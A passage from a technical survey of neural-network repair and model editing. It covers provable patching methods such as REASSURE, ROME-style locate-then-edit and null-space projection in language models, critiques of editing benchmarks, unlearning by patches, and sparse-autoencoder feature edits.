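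The collision-avoidance safety rule applies to a five-dimensional region, but the proof covers only ten flat slices of it. Of 5,466 violations outside those slices, 290 remained after the repair. The rule also allowed either of two manoeuvres, but a linear program cannot express a choice between them, so Sotoudeh and Thakur required whichever one the faulty network already scored higher. Their method was still a large advance on the earlier one by Goldberger and colleagues, which Sotoudeh and Thakur say could repair only three points of this network after running for days.

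### A patch for one linear region

Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, also proves preservation for part of the input space. It adds a small patch network for each faulty linear region, in three steps:

1. Find the m inequalities aᵢx ≤ bᵢ that bound the region A around the faulty input. They follow from which units are on.
2. Find a correction p(x) = cx + d such that f + p meets the specification throughout A and the largest value of |p| on A is as small as possible. This is another linear program.
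3. Build a *support network* g that outputs 1 on A and falls quickly to 0 outside it.

The support network consists of ramps. The function r(t) = max(γt + 1, 0) − max(γt, 0) equals 1 when t is at least 0, and 0 when t is −1/γ or less. A large γ makes the ramp steep. Applying it to each side of A gives

g(x) = max(Σ r(bᵢ − aᵢx) − m + 1, 0)

Inside A, all m ramps equal 1, so g is 1. Once x is far enough beyond any side, that ramp is 0 and so is g. The complete patch is

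h(x) = max(p(x) + K·g(x) − K, 0) − max(−p(x) + K·g(x) − K, 0)

where K is at least as large as |p| can ever be. When g is 1, the K terms cancel and h equals p. When g is 0, both maxima are 0 and the patch has no effect.

Fu and Li's two-unit network must keep its output between 0 and 2, but outputs range from 0 to 3 in the region where both units are on. Multiplying the outputs in that region by two thirds repairs the fault. The largest change is 1, and no correction can have a smaller maximum because an output of 3 has to fall to 2. Fu and Li print a different correction, −½x₁ − ½x₂, but it is wrong because it lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) from 0 to −0.3, which violates the specification.

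The patch keeps the output for the input (0, 1) at 1, whereas the crude edit to one weight changed it to 0.5. But the patched region makes up 55 per cent of all possible inputs, and only one sixth of all inputs were faulty, so the patch still changes many outputs that were acceptable.

Fu and Li's theorem on limited side effects holds for every γ above some threshold. It has two parts:

- In any linear region that does not touch A, the outputs stay exactly the same.
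- Any region that touches A and met the specification before the repair still meets it afterwards.

The proof of preservation covers only regions that do not touch A. In neighbouring regions, outputs may change as long as they remain within the specification. If the owner has specified nothing for inputs there, the theorem does not limit how their outputs change. Fu and Li leave finding a sufficient value of γ to future work, so an owner cannot tell from the theorem whether a chosen value is large enough. Very large values are also risky because the proof assumes exact arithmetic, and some of the radiotherapy repairs failed when they used large weights with 16-bit numbers.

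### Patches in practice

Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a simplified collision-avoidance network with three inputs and about 3,000 parameters. REASSURE repaired 87 faulty regions in 2.5 seconds, and accuracy fell from 97.9 to 97.8 per cent. None of the 79 correct regions they checked became faulty. Sotoudeh and Thakur's method took 26 seconds on the same task and reduced accuracy to 85.6 per cent.

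Each patch added 66 parameters on average, so 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly twice the size of the original network. The two-channel method adds one copy of the network however many faults there are, so REASSURE adds fewer parameters only when it repairs fewer than about 45 regions.

On a digit classifier, Fu and Li patched 100 misclassified test images, and accuracy on the test set rose from 98.0 to 99.0 per cent. The test set has 10,000 images, so the gain equals the number of images they patched, and the patches had almost no net effect on the other images. A linear region around one image in a space of 784 pixels probably contains few other real images.

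Fu and Li built patches for AlexNet, an image classifier with about 60 million parameters, from the activations of a late layer. These patches were about a thousand times smaller than patches built from the pixels, but still averaged 500,000 parameters. The guarantee then applies to regions of that layer's activations, which may correspond to widely scattered images. After they repaired the network on 50 photographs, its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 81.3 per cent.

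A test on a robotic ankle shows that a repair can meet its specification and still perform worse. In *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023) trained a network with three hidden layers of 32 units each to control a prosthesis from leg sensors. They compared REASSURE with their own repair method, NNRepLayer, so they had a stake in the result.

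When the specification limited the ankle's angle, REASSURE took 14 seconds, corrected 97 per cent of unseen violations and introduced no new ones. But it produced large control values inside the repaired regions. Its outputs differed from the original's by 2.3 on average, compared with 1.4 for NNRepLayer and 1.2 for fine-tuning. The specification did not require the ankle to keep following a natural gait, so poor control did not violate it.

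REASSURE did much worse when the specification limited how fast the angle could change. It corrected only 19 per cent of the violations and made 85 per cent of the safe test samples unsafe. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes one fixed set of permitted outputs, whereas here the permitted angle depends on the previous angle, which is one of the network's inputs. Steep ramps at the edge of a patch are also likely to cause the sudden movements that the specification forbids.

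NNRepLayer handled both rules and broke at most 0.2 per cent of safe samples, but it needed two to four minutes on average. It uses a solver to find new weights in one layer that satisfy the specification while staying close to the training data. Because the method keeps the ordinary architecture, the solver must also determine whether each unit is on for each sample. With 150 samples and one layer of 32 units, there are up to 4,800 of these yes-or-no choices. With 1,000 samples and a layer of 256 units, there are up to 256,000, and Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after ten hours and took the best repair it had found.

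Their proof covers only the samples in the program. To cover a whole region, they propose alternating repair with a *verifier*, a tool that searches for remaining violations. Each violation it finds goes into the next repair. If the verifier proves that none are left, the repaired network meets the specification everywhere in the region. However, this process is not guaranteed to end.

### Why verification is hard

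A verifier must determine whether any input in a region makes the network violate its specification. For ReLU networks this problem is *NP-complete*. This means that a computer can quickly check a proposed violation, and that a fast way to decide whether one exists would give a fast way to solve every other problem whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly. Nobody has found such a method, and most researchers believe none exists.

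The evidence for a violation is the on/off pattern of the units. Fixing that pattern makes the network linear, so a linear program can quickly confirm that a violating input exists.

To see why finding the pattern is hard, consider a logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables and m conditions, each of the form "a or b or not c". Solving such puzzles is a standard NP-complete problem, and a small ReLU network can represent any of them. Give the network one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means yes and 0 means no. For each variable xᵢ, add the term

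max(2xᵢ − 1, 0) + max(1 − 2xᵢ, 0)

which reaches its highest value, 1, only when xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. For each condition, add a term such as

1 − max(1 − a − b − (1 − c), 0)

which never exceeds 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, it equals 1 only if the condition holds. The sum of all the terms therefore reaches n + m only if the inputs solve the puzzle. Verifying that the output always stays below n + m means proving that the puzzle has no solution, so a fast verifier for all ReLU networks would solve every such puzzle quickly. One hidden layer is enough to make the problem this hard.

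In the worst case, a verifier may have to consider 2ᵏ patterns for k units, so adding one unit can double the work. Real networks are often easier to verify, and existing verifiers handle many of them. But a method that works for hundreds of units may not work for millions.

The repair methods above avoid this problem by solving easier ones. Running the network on a listed input gives its on/off pattern, so no search is needed. REASSURE takes time polynomial in the number of faulty regions, but someone has to find those regions first, and there may be exponentially many.

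### Keeping the original architecture

Later researchers have tried to keep the speed of linear programming without adding a second channel or a growing set of patches. Sun and colleagues mention APRNN, which also reduces repair to a linear program but preserves the network's architecture. In an ordinary network, the output stays linear in the changes to one layer if the program also requires every unit to keep its on/off state at the listed inputs. This requirement avoids the jumps of the two-channel network but excludes any repair that needs to switch a unit on or off.

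*Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) replaces exact outputs with bounds. For example, suppose a unit computes max(wx, 0) for x between −1 and 1, with w positive. Its highest output is w, so the single inequality w ≤ 0.8 keeps the output at or below 0.8 for infinitely many inputs. If w was 1, the smallest change that satisfies the inequality is to lower w by 0.2.

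In a deep network, the highest output is not a linear function of the weights. Tao and Thakur's method, PREPARED, therefore computes bounds on the outputs that depend on the new weights and are easier to handle. If the bounds satisfy the specification, so do the true outputs. In any such approach, a loose bound can exclude a good repair or force a larger change than necessary.

PREPARED took at most 45 seconds to edit networks from an annual verification competition's benchmarks so that they met properties they had violated. Tao and Thakur also edited image classifiers, and versions of the language model BERT that classify sentiment, to make them robust to small changes in the input. These are more ambitious targets than a collision-avoidance network, but the proof still covers only the specified region. Outside it, the method relies on keeping the weight changes small, which can still change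 outputs substantially, as with the ReLU unit whose output moved from 10 to 15.

In 2026, Sun and colleagues gave up the proof to address the problem of scale. Their method, SHARPEN, estimates which neurons contribute most to a fault and searches for better weights. It usually lowers accuracy by less than 2 per cent, but this is a measured result that may not hold for other inputs.

### Deleting training data with a patch

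Li and colleagues use patches like REASSURE's for *unlearning*, which means removing the influence of particular training examples from a model. The model's owner may have to do this when people exercise their legal right to have their data erased. Their method, PRUNE, patches the network so that it gives a wrong answer on the deleted example.

For a single example, their theorem guarantees that the network's answer on that example changes and that its answers on all other training examples stay the same. But the patch gives every input in the linear region the new label, so the theorem can hold only if the region contains no other training example that had a different label.

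To delete many examples, PRUNE groups similar ones and, where possible, uses one correction for each group. The theorem for this case guarantees only that a chosen share of the deleted examples will get a different answer, and it does not cover the remaining examples. Deleting 500 examples from a digit classifier with two layers of 256 units left test accuracy unchanged, but with VGG16, a larger network for small photographs, accuracy fell by 4 points. The time saved can be modest, since deleting 300 digit examples took 83 per cent as long as training a new model.

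Li and colleagues call this unlearning "certifiable" because an auditor can query the model and see that it now gets the deleted examples wrong. This doesn't show that the model behaves as if it had never seen them. When Li and colleagues retrained networks without the deleted examples, the networks still got most of them right, having learned from similar ones.

PRUNE may even make deleted examples easier to identify. Li and colleagues ran an attack meant to identify which examples a model was trained on. It picked out 83 per cent of the deleted digits after full retraining but only 1 per cent after PRUNE, so the patched examples look different from examples the model has never seen. Anyone who removes the patch also restores the old behaviour. The patch must also store the boundaries of its region, which show roughly where the deleted example was.

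### What a proof explains

A proof makes a repair predictable on the inputs it covers, often in terms that a non-specialist can follow. For example, a pilot can assess the statement, "Whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn." The proof does not explain why the network previously gave different advice or what the changed weights do.

The linear program sets each number to help satisfy the inequalities with the least total change, regardless of the unit's role. An owner who wants fewer changes can minimise the sum of their sizes, which tends to leave many weights unchanged. In a small example from Sotoudeh and Thakur, this met one specification by changing one of four weights.

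How readable a patch is depends on the inputs. Fu and Li's collision-avoidance network has three inputs, the intruder's two position coordinates and its heading. After they removed redundant inequalities, an average of 3.28 per region remained. A person could read such a patch as a rule for how much to adjust the scores when the intruder is within certain limits. In the digit classifier, each region starts with 512 inequalities in 784 pixel values, so nobody could read the patch that way, although the same theorem applies. Patches for adjacent regions are also harder to read, because each correction has to cancel the one before it.

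Claude's repair of the jawbone rule has the opposite strengths, because it came with an explanation but the evidence that it preserved other decisions came only from sampling. An owner could combine the two approaches by running a verifier on an edit that somebody can already explain. This may well be feasible for the radiotherapy networks, which have only 32 ReLU units and rules made up of linear inequalities. The pilot networks have a few regressions, so a proof of complete preservation would fail for them, but a verifier could show exactly where the regressions are.

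## Editing located weights in language models

A large language model has billions of weights, too many for anyone to read the way Claude read the 433 in a radiotherapy network. But if the model stored each fact in a known place, its owner would need to understand only that place. *Locate-then-edit* methods try to find where a fact is stored, write the new fact there and leave the other weights unchanged.

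These methods act on the *feed-forward* blocks of a language model. The model passes a text through a stack of layers and keeps a list of numbers, the hidden state, for each token. Each layer adds the outputs of an attention block and a feed-forward block to the hidden state. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, while the feed-forward block works on one token at a time. The feed-forward block computes a long list of activations k, then multiplies it by a weight matrix W to get its output v = Wk.

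Locate-then-edit methods treat W as a memory. The activations k are a *key* that represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the output v is the *value* that W returns for that key. Later layers can derive the tower's location, Seattle, from v. To change the fact, the editor changes W so that the same key returns a different value.

### Finding the layer

Most of these methods descend from ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used to test a theory about how models store facts. They chose the layer by *causal tracing*, which runs the model on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" under three conditions:

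1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the subject, so the model will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one clean hidden state, for one token at one layer.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, the restored state matters for recalling the fact. Repeating the last run for every token and layer maps the states that matter.

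Meng and colleagues averaged such maps over 1,000 statements for GPT-2 XL, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only up to 1.6. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

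An editor traces each model once, before editing it. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so tracing a ten-token sentence takes 480 restored runs, and tracing 1,000 such sentences takes 480,000.

### Writing the new value

ROME next computes the key, k₁, by averaging the activations at the subject's last token over about 50 short random texts that end with the subject's name. It then keeps the weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the new value, v₁, a feed-forward output that makes the model give the new answer. A penalty discourages values that change how the model completes "The Space Needle is a".

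The edit itself is a formula. Let r = v₁ − Wk₁, the difference between the new value and the current one. Then

W′ = W + r(C⁻¹k₁)ᵀ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C is the covariance of the keys, without subtracting their mean, and measures how strongly keys in ordinary text point in each direction. ROME estimates it once from a sample of Wikipedia. Of all the changes that map k₁ exactly to v₁, ROME's update changes the values of the other stored keys least, measured by total squared error.

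The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so its rank is one. It can alter every entry of W, but if W has m rows and n columns, only m + n numbers determine the change. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how this regularity can reveal the edited layer, which would help an auditor.

Any other key k₂ receives a share of the same change:

W′k₂ − Wk₂ = r × (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₂) / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

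A two-dimensional example shows how large this leak can be. Let W return every key unchanged, and let k₁ = (1, 0). The editor wants k₁ to return (1, 2) instead of (1, 0), so r = (0, 2). If C is the identity matrix, meaning that ordinary keys are spread equally in all directions, the formula adds 2 to the lower-left entry of W and changes nothing else.

The vector k₂ = (0.6, 0.8) has an overlap with k₁ of 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. The edit changes the output for k₂ from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 2.0), a difference of (0, 1.2), which is 60 per cent of r. If k₁ stands for the Space Needle and k₂ for another Seattle landmark, an edit that places the first in Paris would also move the second most of the way there.

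The covariance term reduces the leak to keys that are common in ordinary text. Suppose the direction of k₂ has ten times as much weight in C as the direction at right angles to it. The share then falls from 0.6 to 0.06/0.676, or about 0.09, because the update lies mostly along the direction that ordinary keys use less. A rare subject gets less protection because its key contributes little to C.

An edit takes seconds once the preparation is complete. In *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured 12 seconds per edit for ROME on one graphics processor, and up to 19 seconds for its successors.

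### Protecting chosen keys completely

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to eliminate an edit's effect on other facts. They collect the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix K₀ and allow only changes Δ for which ΔK₀ = 0, so every protected key returns exactly the same value as before. Sotoudeh and Thakur's linear program can protect listed inputs with the same kind of condition.

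To find such changes, AlphaEdit computes the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which are perpendicular directions. Each eigenvalue measures how far the protected keys extend along its direction. Directions with an eigenvalue of zero form the *null space*, where the protected keys have no component. AlphaEdit projects each edit onto the null space, so the edit acts only along those directions. The projection matrix depends on the protected keys and not on the edit, so an editor computes it once.

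In the example, protecting k₂ leaves only the direction (0.8, −0.6). The edit that still gives k₁ its full new value is

W′ = W + r(1, −0.75)

For k₁ the row (1, −0.75) gives 1, so the whole change arrives. For k₂ it gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, so the leak is gone. But a third key, (0.8, −0.6), which nobody protected, now receives 125 per cent of the change, compared with 80 per cent before. Projection protects the keys on the list and can increase the damage to others. (AlphaEdit also penalises large changes, so in practice k₁ reaches its new value only approximately.)

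The method therefore assumes that the sampled facts represent everything the owner wants to keep. It also needs unused directions, so no edit would be possible in the two-dimensional memory if the owner protected the third key as well. Real keys have many more dimensions, but still far fewer than 100,000, so the sampled keys probably extend at least slightly in every direction. Fang and colleagues report that eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, and they treat any below 0.01 as zero. The edits therefore use only an approximation of the null space for which preservation is proved.

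The AlphaEdit paper reports a test of 2,000 edits to Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, using facts about subjects similar to the edited ones. Before editing, the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the edit's new answer in 89.5 per cent of cases. This fell to 67.9 per cent after AlphaEdit and to 51.6 per cent after MEMIT, a successor of ROME that writes many facts at once. Choosing between the two answers at random would give 50 per cent. Projection therefore preserved much more of the original behaviour than MEMIT did, but not all of it. AlphaEdit preserved general ability better, and scores on six language tests held up after 3,000 edits.

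### Does the location matter?

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a collection of false statements they compiled, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. An edit succeeds if the model then finds the false answer more probable than the true one. For neighbouring subjects, such as other physicists, the true answer should still win. These are the percentages for single edits to GPT-2 XL:

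| Method | Edited statement | Rewordings | Neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Fine-tuning either spread the false answer to other subjects or failed to carry it over to new wordings, while ROME mostly avoided both problems. Edits also generalised best at the last token of the subject's name and around layer 18, close to where tracing had found the strongest effect. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how a model stores facts. If they were right, a single discovery would make edits both easier to understand and more faithful.

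Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, applied ROME and other editing methods to CounterFact statements and found that causal tracing did not predict which layer was best to edit. A successful edit therefore does not confirm that the original fact was stored in the edited layer.

This may be because each layer adds its output to the hidden state, and later layers take the total as input. A strong enough value added at any layer early enough for later ones to use it can override the old answer, wherever that answer came from. Meng and colleagues had themselves conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward blocks could store a given fact equally well. If so, tracing may find the right general region of the model but can't identify a specific layer within it.

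Later work has mostly avoided the dispute. *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements, applies ROME at a software toolkit's default layer without causal tracing. Xu and colleagues choose a layer for each fact, which worked better in their tests than always editing the layer that ROME uses. Editing the chosen layer and its two neighbours worked better still.

This result shows that the choice of layer matters, but it doesn't support causal tracing. Xu and colleagues pick the layer where the required change is smallest relative to the size of the weights and the strength of the activations. A fact is easy to write at that layer, but the model may not have stored it there. They also conclude that knowledge is spread across layers.

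An owner who knows where an edit was made can also predict little about its consequences. After ROME edited GPT-2 XL to make Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model generated text in which he had worked with the physician Joseph Lister and invented the first vaccine. Neither claim was part of the edit, and nobody could have found them by inspecting the changed weights. Edits also work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle does not change which landmark it gives for Seattle, which needs a second edit. Of the four senses of interpretability, ROME's edits meet the requirement of being clearly statable, but they are much less predictable than the claim about location suggests.

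### How earlier tests flattered the methods

Published success rates for editing were often close to 100 per cent. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited models would answer an ordinary user correctly. They built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions drawn from three existing sets, and edited each model only on questions it had got wrong. This is closer to repair than inserting false statements is.

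Earlier tests made the task easier in four ways. They asked the question in exactly the words used for the edit, with no surrounding instructions. They used *teacher forcing*, which feeds the model the correct words of the answer as it goes along. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model starts with the wrong first name, the test replaces it with "Wilhelm" before the model predicts the next word. They also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one and gave credit for partial matches.

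Yang and colleagues removed these advantages in controlled tests of Llama 3 on 3,000 questions. FT-M is a variant of fine-tuning. Each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Test | ROME | MEMIT | FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier practice | 98.5% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Instructions precede the question | 93.0% | 90.7% | 93.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% | 80.0% |
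| A language model judges the answer as a whole | 78.3% | 70.4% | 75.1% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 55.6% | 52.9% | 52.8% |

Letting the models finish their answers had the largest effect. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it, went off topic or contradicted themselves. One said that April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st", then added "April 2nd". A contradiction is a real failure, but some users would forgive a repeated name, so the last row may be slightly too strict.

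The study's best-known figure is an average success rate of 38.5 per cent for single edits to Llama 2, against about 96 per cent in earlier reports. That average covers six methods, including two that add a memory to the model and scored 1.2 and 21.6 per cent. The four that change existing weights averaged 52 per cent, which is a fairer figure for this kind of repair but still far below the earlier reports.

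The results were much worse when Yang and colleagues made 1,000 successive edits to the same model. None of the three models edited with ROME or MEMIT then answered more than 0.2 per cent of the edited questions correctly. FT-M reached 40.5 per cent, while the other methods averaged 2.8 per cent, calculated from the paper's table. Yang and colleagues report that average as 9.3 per cent, which matches their table only if FT-M is included.

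Editing in larger batches did not solve the problem. MEMIT did best when it wrote all 1,000 facts at once, and FT-M did best when it wrote them one at a time, but neither reached 30 per cent with Llama 3. In a smaller test with five batches of 20, each new batch damaged the facts MEMIT had written earlier, and MEMIT was also less successful at writing the later batches.

### Fine-tuning as a rival

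These results made fine-tuning a viable option again after the 2022 comparison had seemed to rule it out. For single edits on QAEdit, FT-M scored slightly higher than ROME on Llama 2 and Mistral, another open model, but lower on Llama 3. On reworded questions, it scored higher for all three models. Its single edits also did little damage to unrelated answers, unlike the fine-tuning that Meng and colleagues had tested.

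FT-M led after 1,000 edits, but it also changed most of the models' answers to unrelated questions. Yang and colleagues scored how far each model kept those answers, and FT-M scored 7 per cent on Llama 2, 20 per cent on Mistral and 0.4 per cent on Llama 3. No owner could use a model edited this way, even though it retained many of the corrections.

A more recent comparison uses long passages instead of short facts. In *ManiEdit*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made 500 sequential edits to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and compared its outputs with the target passages using BERTScore, which rates similarity of meaning. On one benchmark, FT-UKE, a recipe for ordinary fine-tuning on such passages, scored 34.8, while MEMIT scored 8.4 and the null-space method EvoEdit scored 25.8. But two newer editing methods, MOSE and the study's own ManiEdit, scored 75.1 and 76.6.

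Fine-tuning beat several specialised methods in 2026, but it did not beat the best ones or lead on every test. On reworded questions from another benchmark, the fine-tuning method FT-UKE scored 18.2, while the editing method AnyEdit++ scored 28.5. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested FT-UKE on only one of their two models and left it out of their main test of general ability.

"Fine-tuning" refers to very different procedures in these studies, which explains some of the disagreement. In *Energy-Regularized Sequential Model Editing on Hyperspheres* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a standard version of fine-tuning collapsed almost immediately under sequential editing. An owner evaluating a new editing method should compare it with a carefully tuned fine-tuning baseline, because a weak baseline is easy to beat.

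### Hundreds and thousands of edits

Small side effects accumulate over many edits. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated value by 1 per cent of its length. After 1,000 edits, the value will have moved by about 32 per cent of its length (√1,000 × 1 per cent) if the shifts point in unrelated directions, but by ten times its length if they all point the same way. Later methods therefore try to keep edits from reinforcing one another.

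MOSE, the method of Xu and colleagues, multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix (roughly, a rotation) instead of adding an update to it. Repeated additions can make the weights grow and make the matrix much more sensitive in some directions than in others, whereas a rotation does neither. A rotation does not by itself preserve behaviour, since turning every value by 90 degrees would leave the matrix just as stable but change every output. MOSE therefore picks the rotation that best fits the new facts while moving the values of a sample of old keys as little as possible.

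Liu, Gu and colleagues found that editing methods failed when the weights of different neurons stopped being evenly spread. So they remove from each edit most of the part that lies along the main directions of the existing weights.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, examined why some recent methods keep working over very long sequences of edits. These methods compute each edit from activations and gradients, and use a running mean and standard deviation of those values to put every new edit on the same scale. Two methods kept working through 20,000 edits to Llama 3, but their performance collapsed when this step was removed. Edits worked better when others had preceded them, because the running mean and standard deviation had become more accurate. An owner with only a few faults to fix would not get this benefit without first making some practice edits, which Ma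 and colleagues recommend as a warm-up.

Ma and colleagues' proof that such edits interfere less and less assumes that the gradients drift more slowly as editing continues. Nobody can observe that drift directly, but the estimates they tracked stabilised.

ManiEdit protects earlier edits with a null-space condition on their keys, but it protects the model's original knowledge only with a penalty, which is heaviest along the directions that ordinary keys use most. Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that AlphaEdit's stricter condition leaves too little room for new edits. Their own condition also reduces this room, because every edit can remove as many directions as it has independent keys.

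The studies reach very different verdicts on how many edits a model can take:

| Study | Sequence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 questions, one at a time | Free answers, judged by a language model | ROME and MEMIT at most 0.2%, FT-M 23 to 53% |
| Fang and colleagues | 2,000 short facts, 100 at a time | New answer more probable than the old one | On Llama 3, ROME 64%, MEMIT 66%, AlphaEdit 99% |
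| Xu and colleagues | 4,000 short facts, one at a time | Model returns the new answer | On Llama 3, ROME and MEMIT 0%, AlphaEdit 90%, MOSE 99% |
| Liu, Gu and colleagues | 5,000 short facts, 100 at a time | Success, rewordings and neighbouring facts | Most older methods collapse well before 3,000, AlphaEdit lasts longest |
| Ma and colleagues | 20,000 edits in 200 steps | Editing performance with and without running normalisation | Two methods keep working with it and collapse without it |
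| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | 500 long passages, one at a time | Accuracy on general language tasks | AnyEdit and RECT near zero after 100, MOSE near zero by 500, ManiEdit within 1 to 2 points on most tasks |

ROME's scores of 64 per cent in one study and 0 per cent in another are not comparable, because the difference comes largely from how the edits were scored. Fang and colleagues checked which of two answers the model gave the higher probability, so a ruined model would still score about 50 per cent. On a second set of facts in the same study, where the new answer had to be the model's first choice, ROME scored only 2 per cent.

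Edits also vary in size. A short fact needs one key, whereas methods for long passages typically cut each passage into chunks and write a value for every chunk, so a hundred passages can involve many more changes than a hundred facts. Xu and colleagues found that MOSE retained 95.7 per cent of general ability while editing short facts. With long passages, however, it lost substantial accuracy within 200 edits, possibly because each passage required more changes. It still reproduced the edited passages almost as well as ManiEdit did, so testing only the edits would not have revealed the loss.

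Every group that proposed a method ranked its own first. Yang and colleagues proposed none, but they did not test AlphaEdit or the newer methods. It is therefore still unknown how those methods would perform when a model has to answer freely after thousands of corrections to its own mistakes.

The tests of general ability do not count regressions either. Qwen2.5 scored 76.5 per cent at deciding whether two sentences mean the same, both before and after ManiEdit's 500 edits, but the score would also stay the same if the model got some questions newly wrong and an equal number newly right.

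## Editing through features that people can name

Some researchers look for the concepts that a language model's activations represent and edit those, because knowing where the model recalls a fact does not show what else depends on the same weights. If a model has a direction in its activations for "particle too faint for the detector", its owner could remove that direction and might know from the name what the repair will affect.

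### Why one neuron serves several functions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a single neuron a poor target for such a repair. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons. Each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and there are too many directions for all of them to be at right angles.

Two neurons, for example, can represent three concepts whose directions are 120 degrees apart: A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87) and C = (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron's activation depends on all three, so switching it off would damage all three. If only one concept is present, we can still identify it by taking the dot product of the activations with each direction and replacing negative results with zero. For A, this gives 1 for A and 0 for B and C.

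The method is less accurate when two concepts are present at once. A and B together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87), from which we recover a strength of 0.5 for each instead of 1. Superposition therefore works well only if few concepts are present at a time.

### Sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that learns such directions from a model's activations, without labels. It has an encoder and a decoder. For activations x, they compute

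z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

The list z is much longer than x, but nearly all its entries are zero. The function σ ensures this by zeroing either every entry below a learned threshold or all but the k largest. Each row of W_dec is a direction in the model's activations, and the matching entry of z measures how strongly that direction is present. With a threshold, training minimises

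‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

The first term penalises inaccurate copies of x, and the second penalises using many directions at once. If σ keeps only the k largest entries, the second term is unnecessary. Researchers call the directions "features" and name each one after the inputs that activate it, often with a language model's help.

The compute needed depends on how much of the model the autoencoders cover. Delisle and Tan (2026) trained each autoencoder in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* on 5 million activations from one layer. Covering many layers of several models takes far more compute. According to *Interpretability-Guided Layer Selection over Subspace Projection* (Lei, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026), training Gemma Scope, Google's collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 language models, took about 15 per cent as much compute as training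 the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The autoencoders need to be trained only once, and the model's owner can reuse them for later repairs.

An autoencoder's copy is never exact. If the owner replaces x with x̂ while the model runs, behaviour can change on every input, even before anyone edits a feature. The usual measure of copying error can make this risk look negligible. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 reproduced 99.96 per cent of the variance in its activations. But a few extremely large activations put about 99.9 per cent of that variance along a single direction. Outside that direction, the autoencoders missed 33 per cent of the variance. If w is the dominant direction's share of the variance, and the autoencoder copies that direction almost perfectly, then

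share missed outside the direction ≈ share missed overall / (1 − w)

For Qwen2.5, the overall figure understated the error elsewhere by a factor of about 890.

The owner can avoid this damage by adding the error back. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, first compute the error x − x̂. They then change one feature's strength from z_f to a chosen value a, decode the result and add the error. Everything except the intended change cancels, which leaves

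x_new = x + (a − z_f)d_f

where d_f is the feature's direction. If a equals z_f, the model behaves exactly as before.

### Three uses in repair

An owner can use features to repair a model in three ways:

- Choosing where to edit. The owner finds the layers whose features respond to the subject of the fault, then edits those layers by some other method.
- Changing activations while the model runs, which researchers call *steering*. The owner applies the equation for x_new at every use. This is a patch, so it adds a running cost.
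- Removing a feature's direction from the weights. This is an edit and adds no running cost.

Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen (2026), in *Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics*, used the third method on attention heads, the parts of an attention block that each decide which tokens to draw information from. A head multiplies each token's activations by a matrix W_K to get a key, which helps determine how much attention the token receives. If u is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1, the edit is

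W_K′ = W_K(I − αuuᵀ)

The edit reduces the part of every input along the direction u by a fraction α before the head computes the key. Setting α to 1 removes that part completely, and setting it to 0.5 halves it. The change to W_K has rank one, as in ROME, and is proportional to α, so setting α to 0.5 averages the original and fully edited weights.

Removing a direction from the weights is less selective than steering. Steering a feature to zero has no effect where the feature is already inactive, whereas the projection changes every input with a component along u. In the example with three concepts, removing the direction of A turns B into (0, 0.87) and C into (0, −0.87) even when A is absent, but steering A to zero would leave both unchanged.

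### A fault in a particle-physics model

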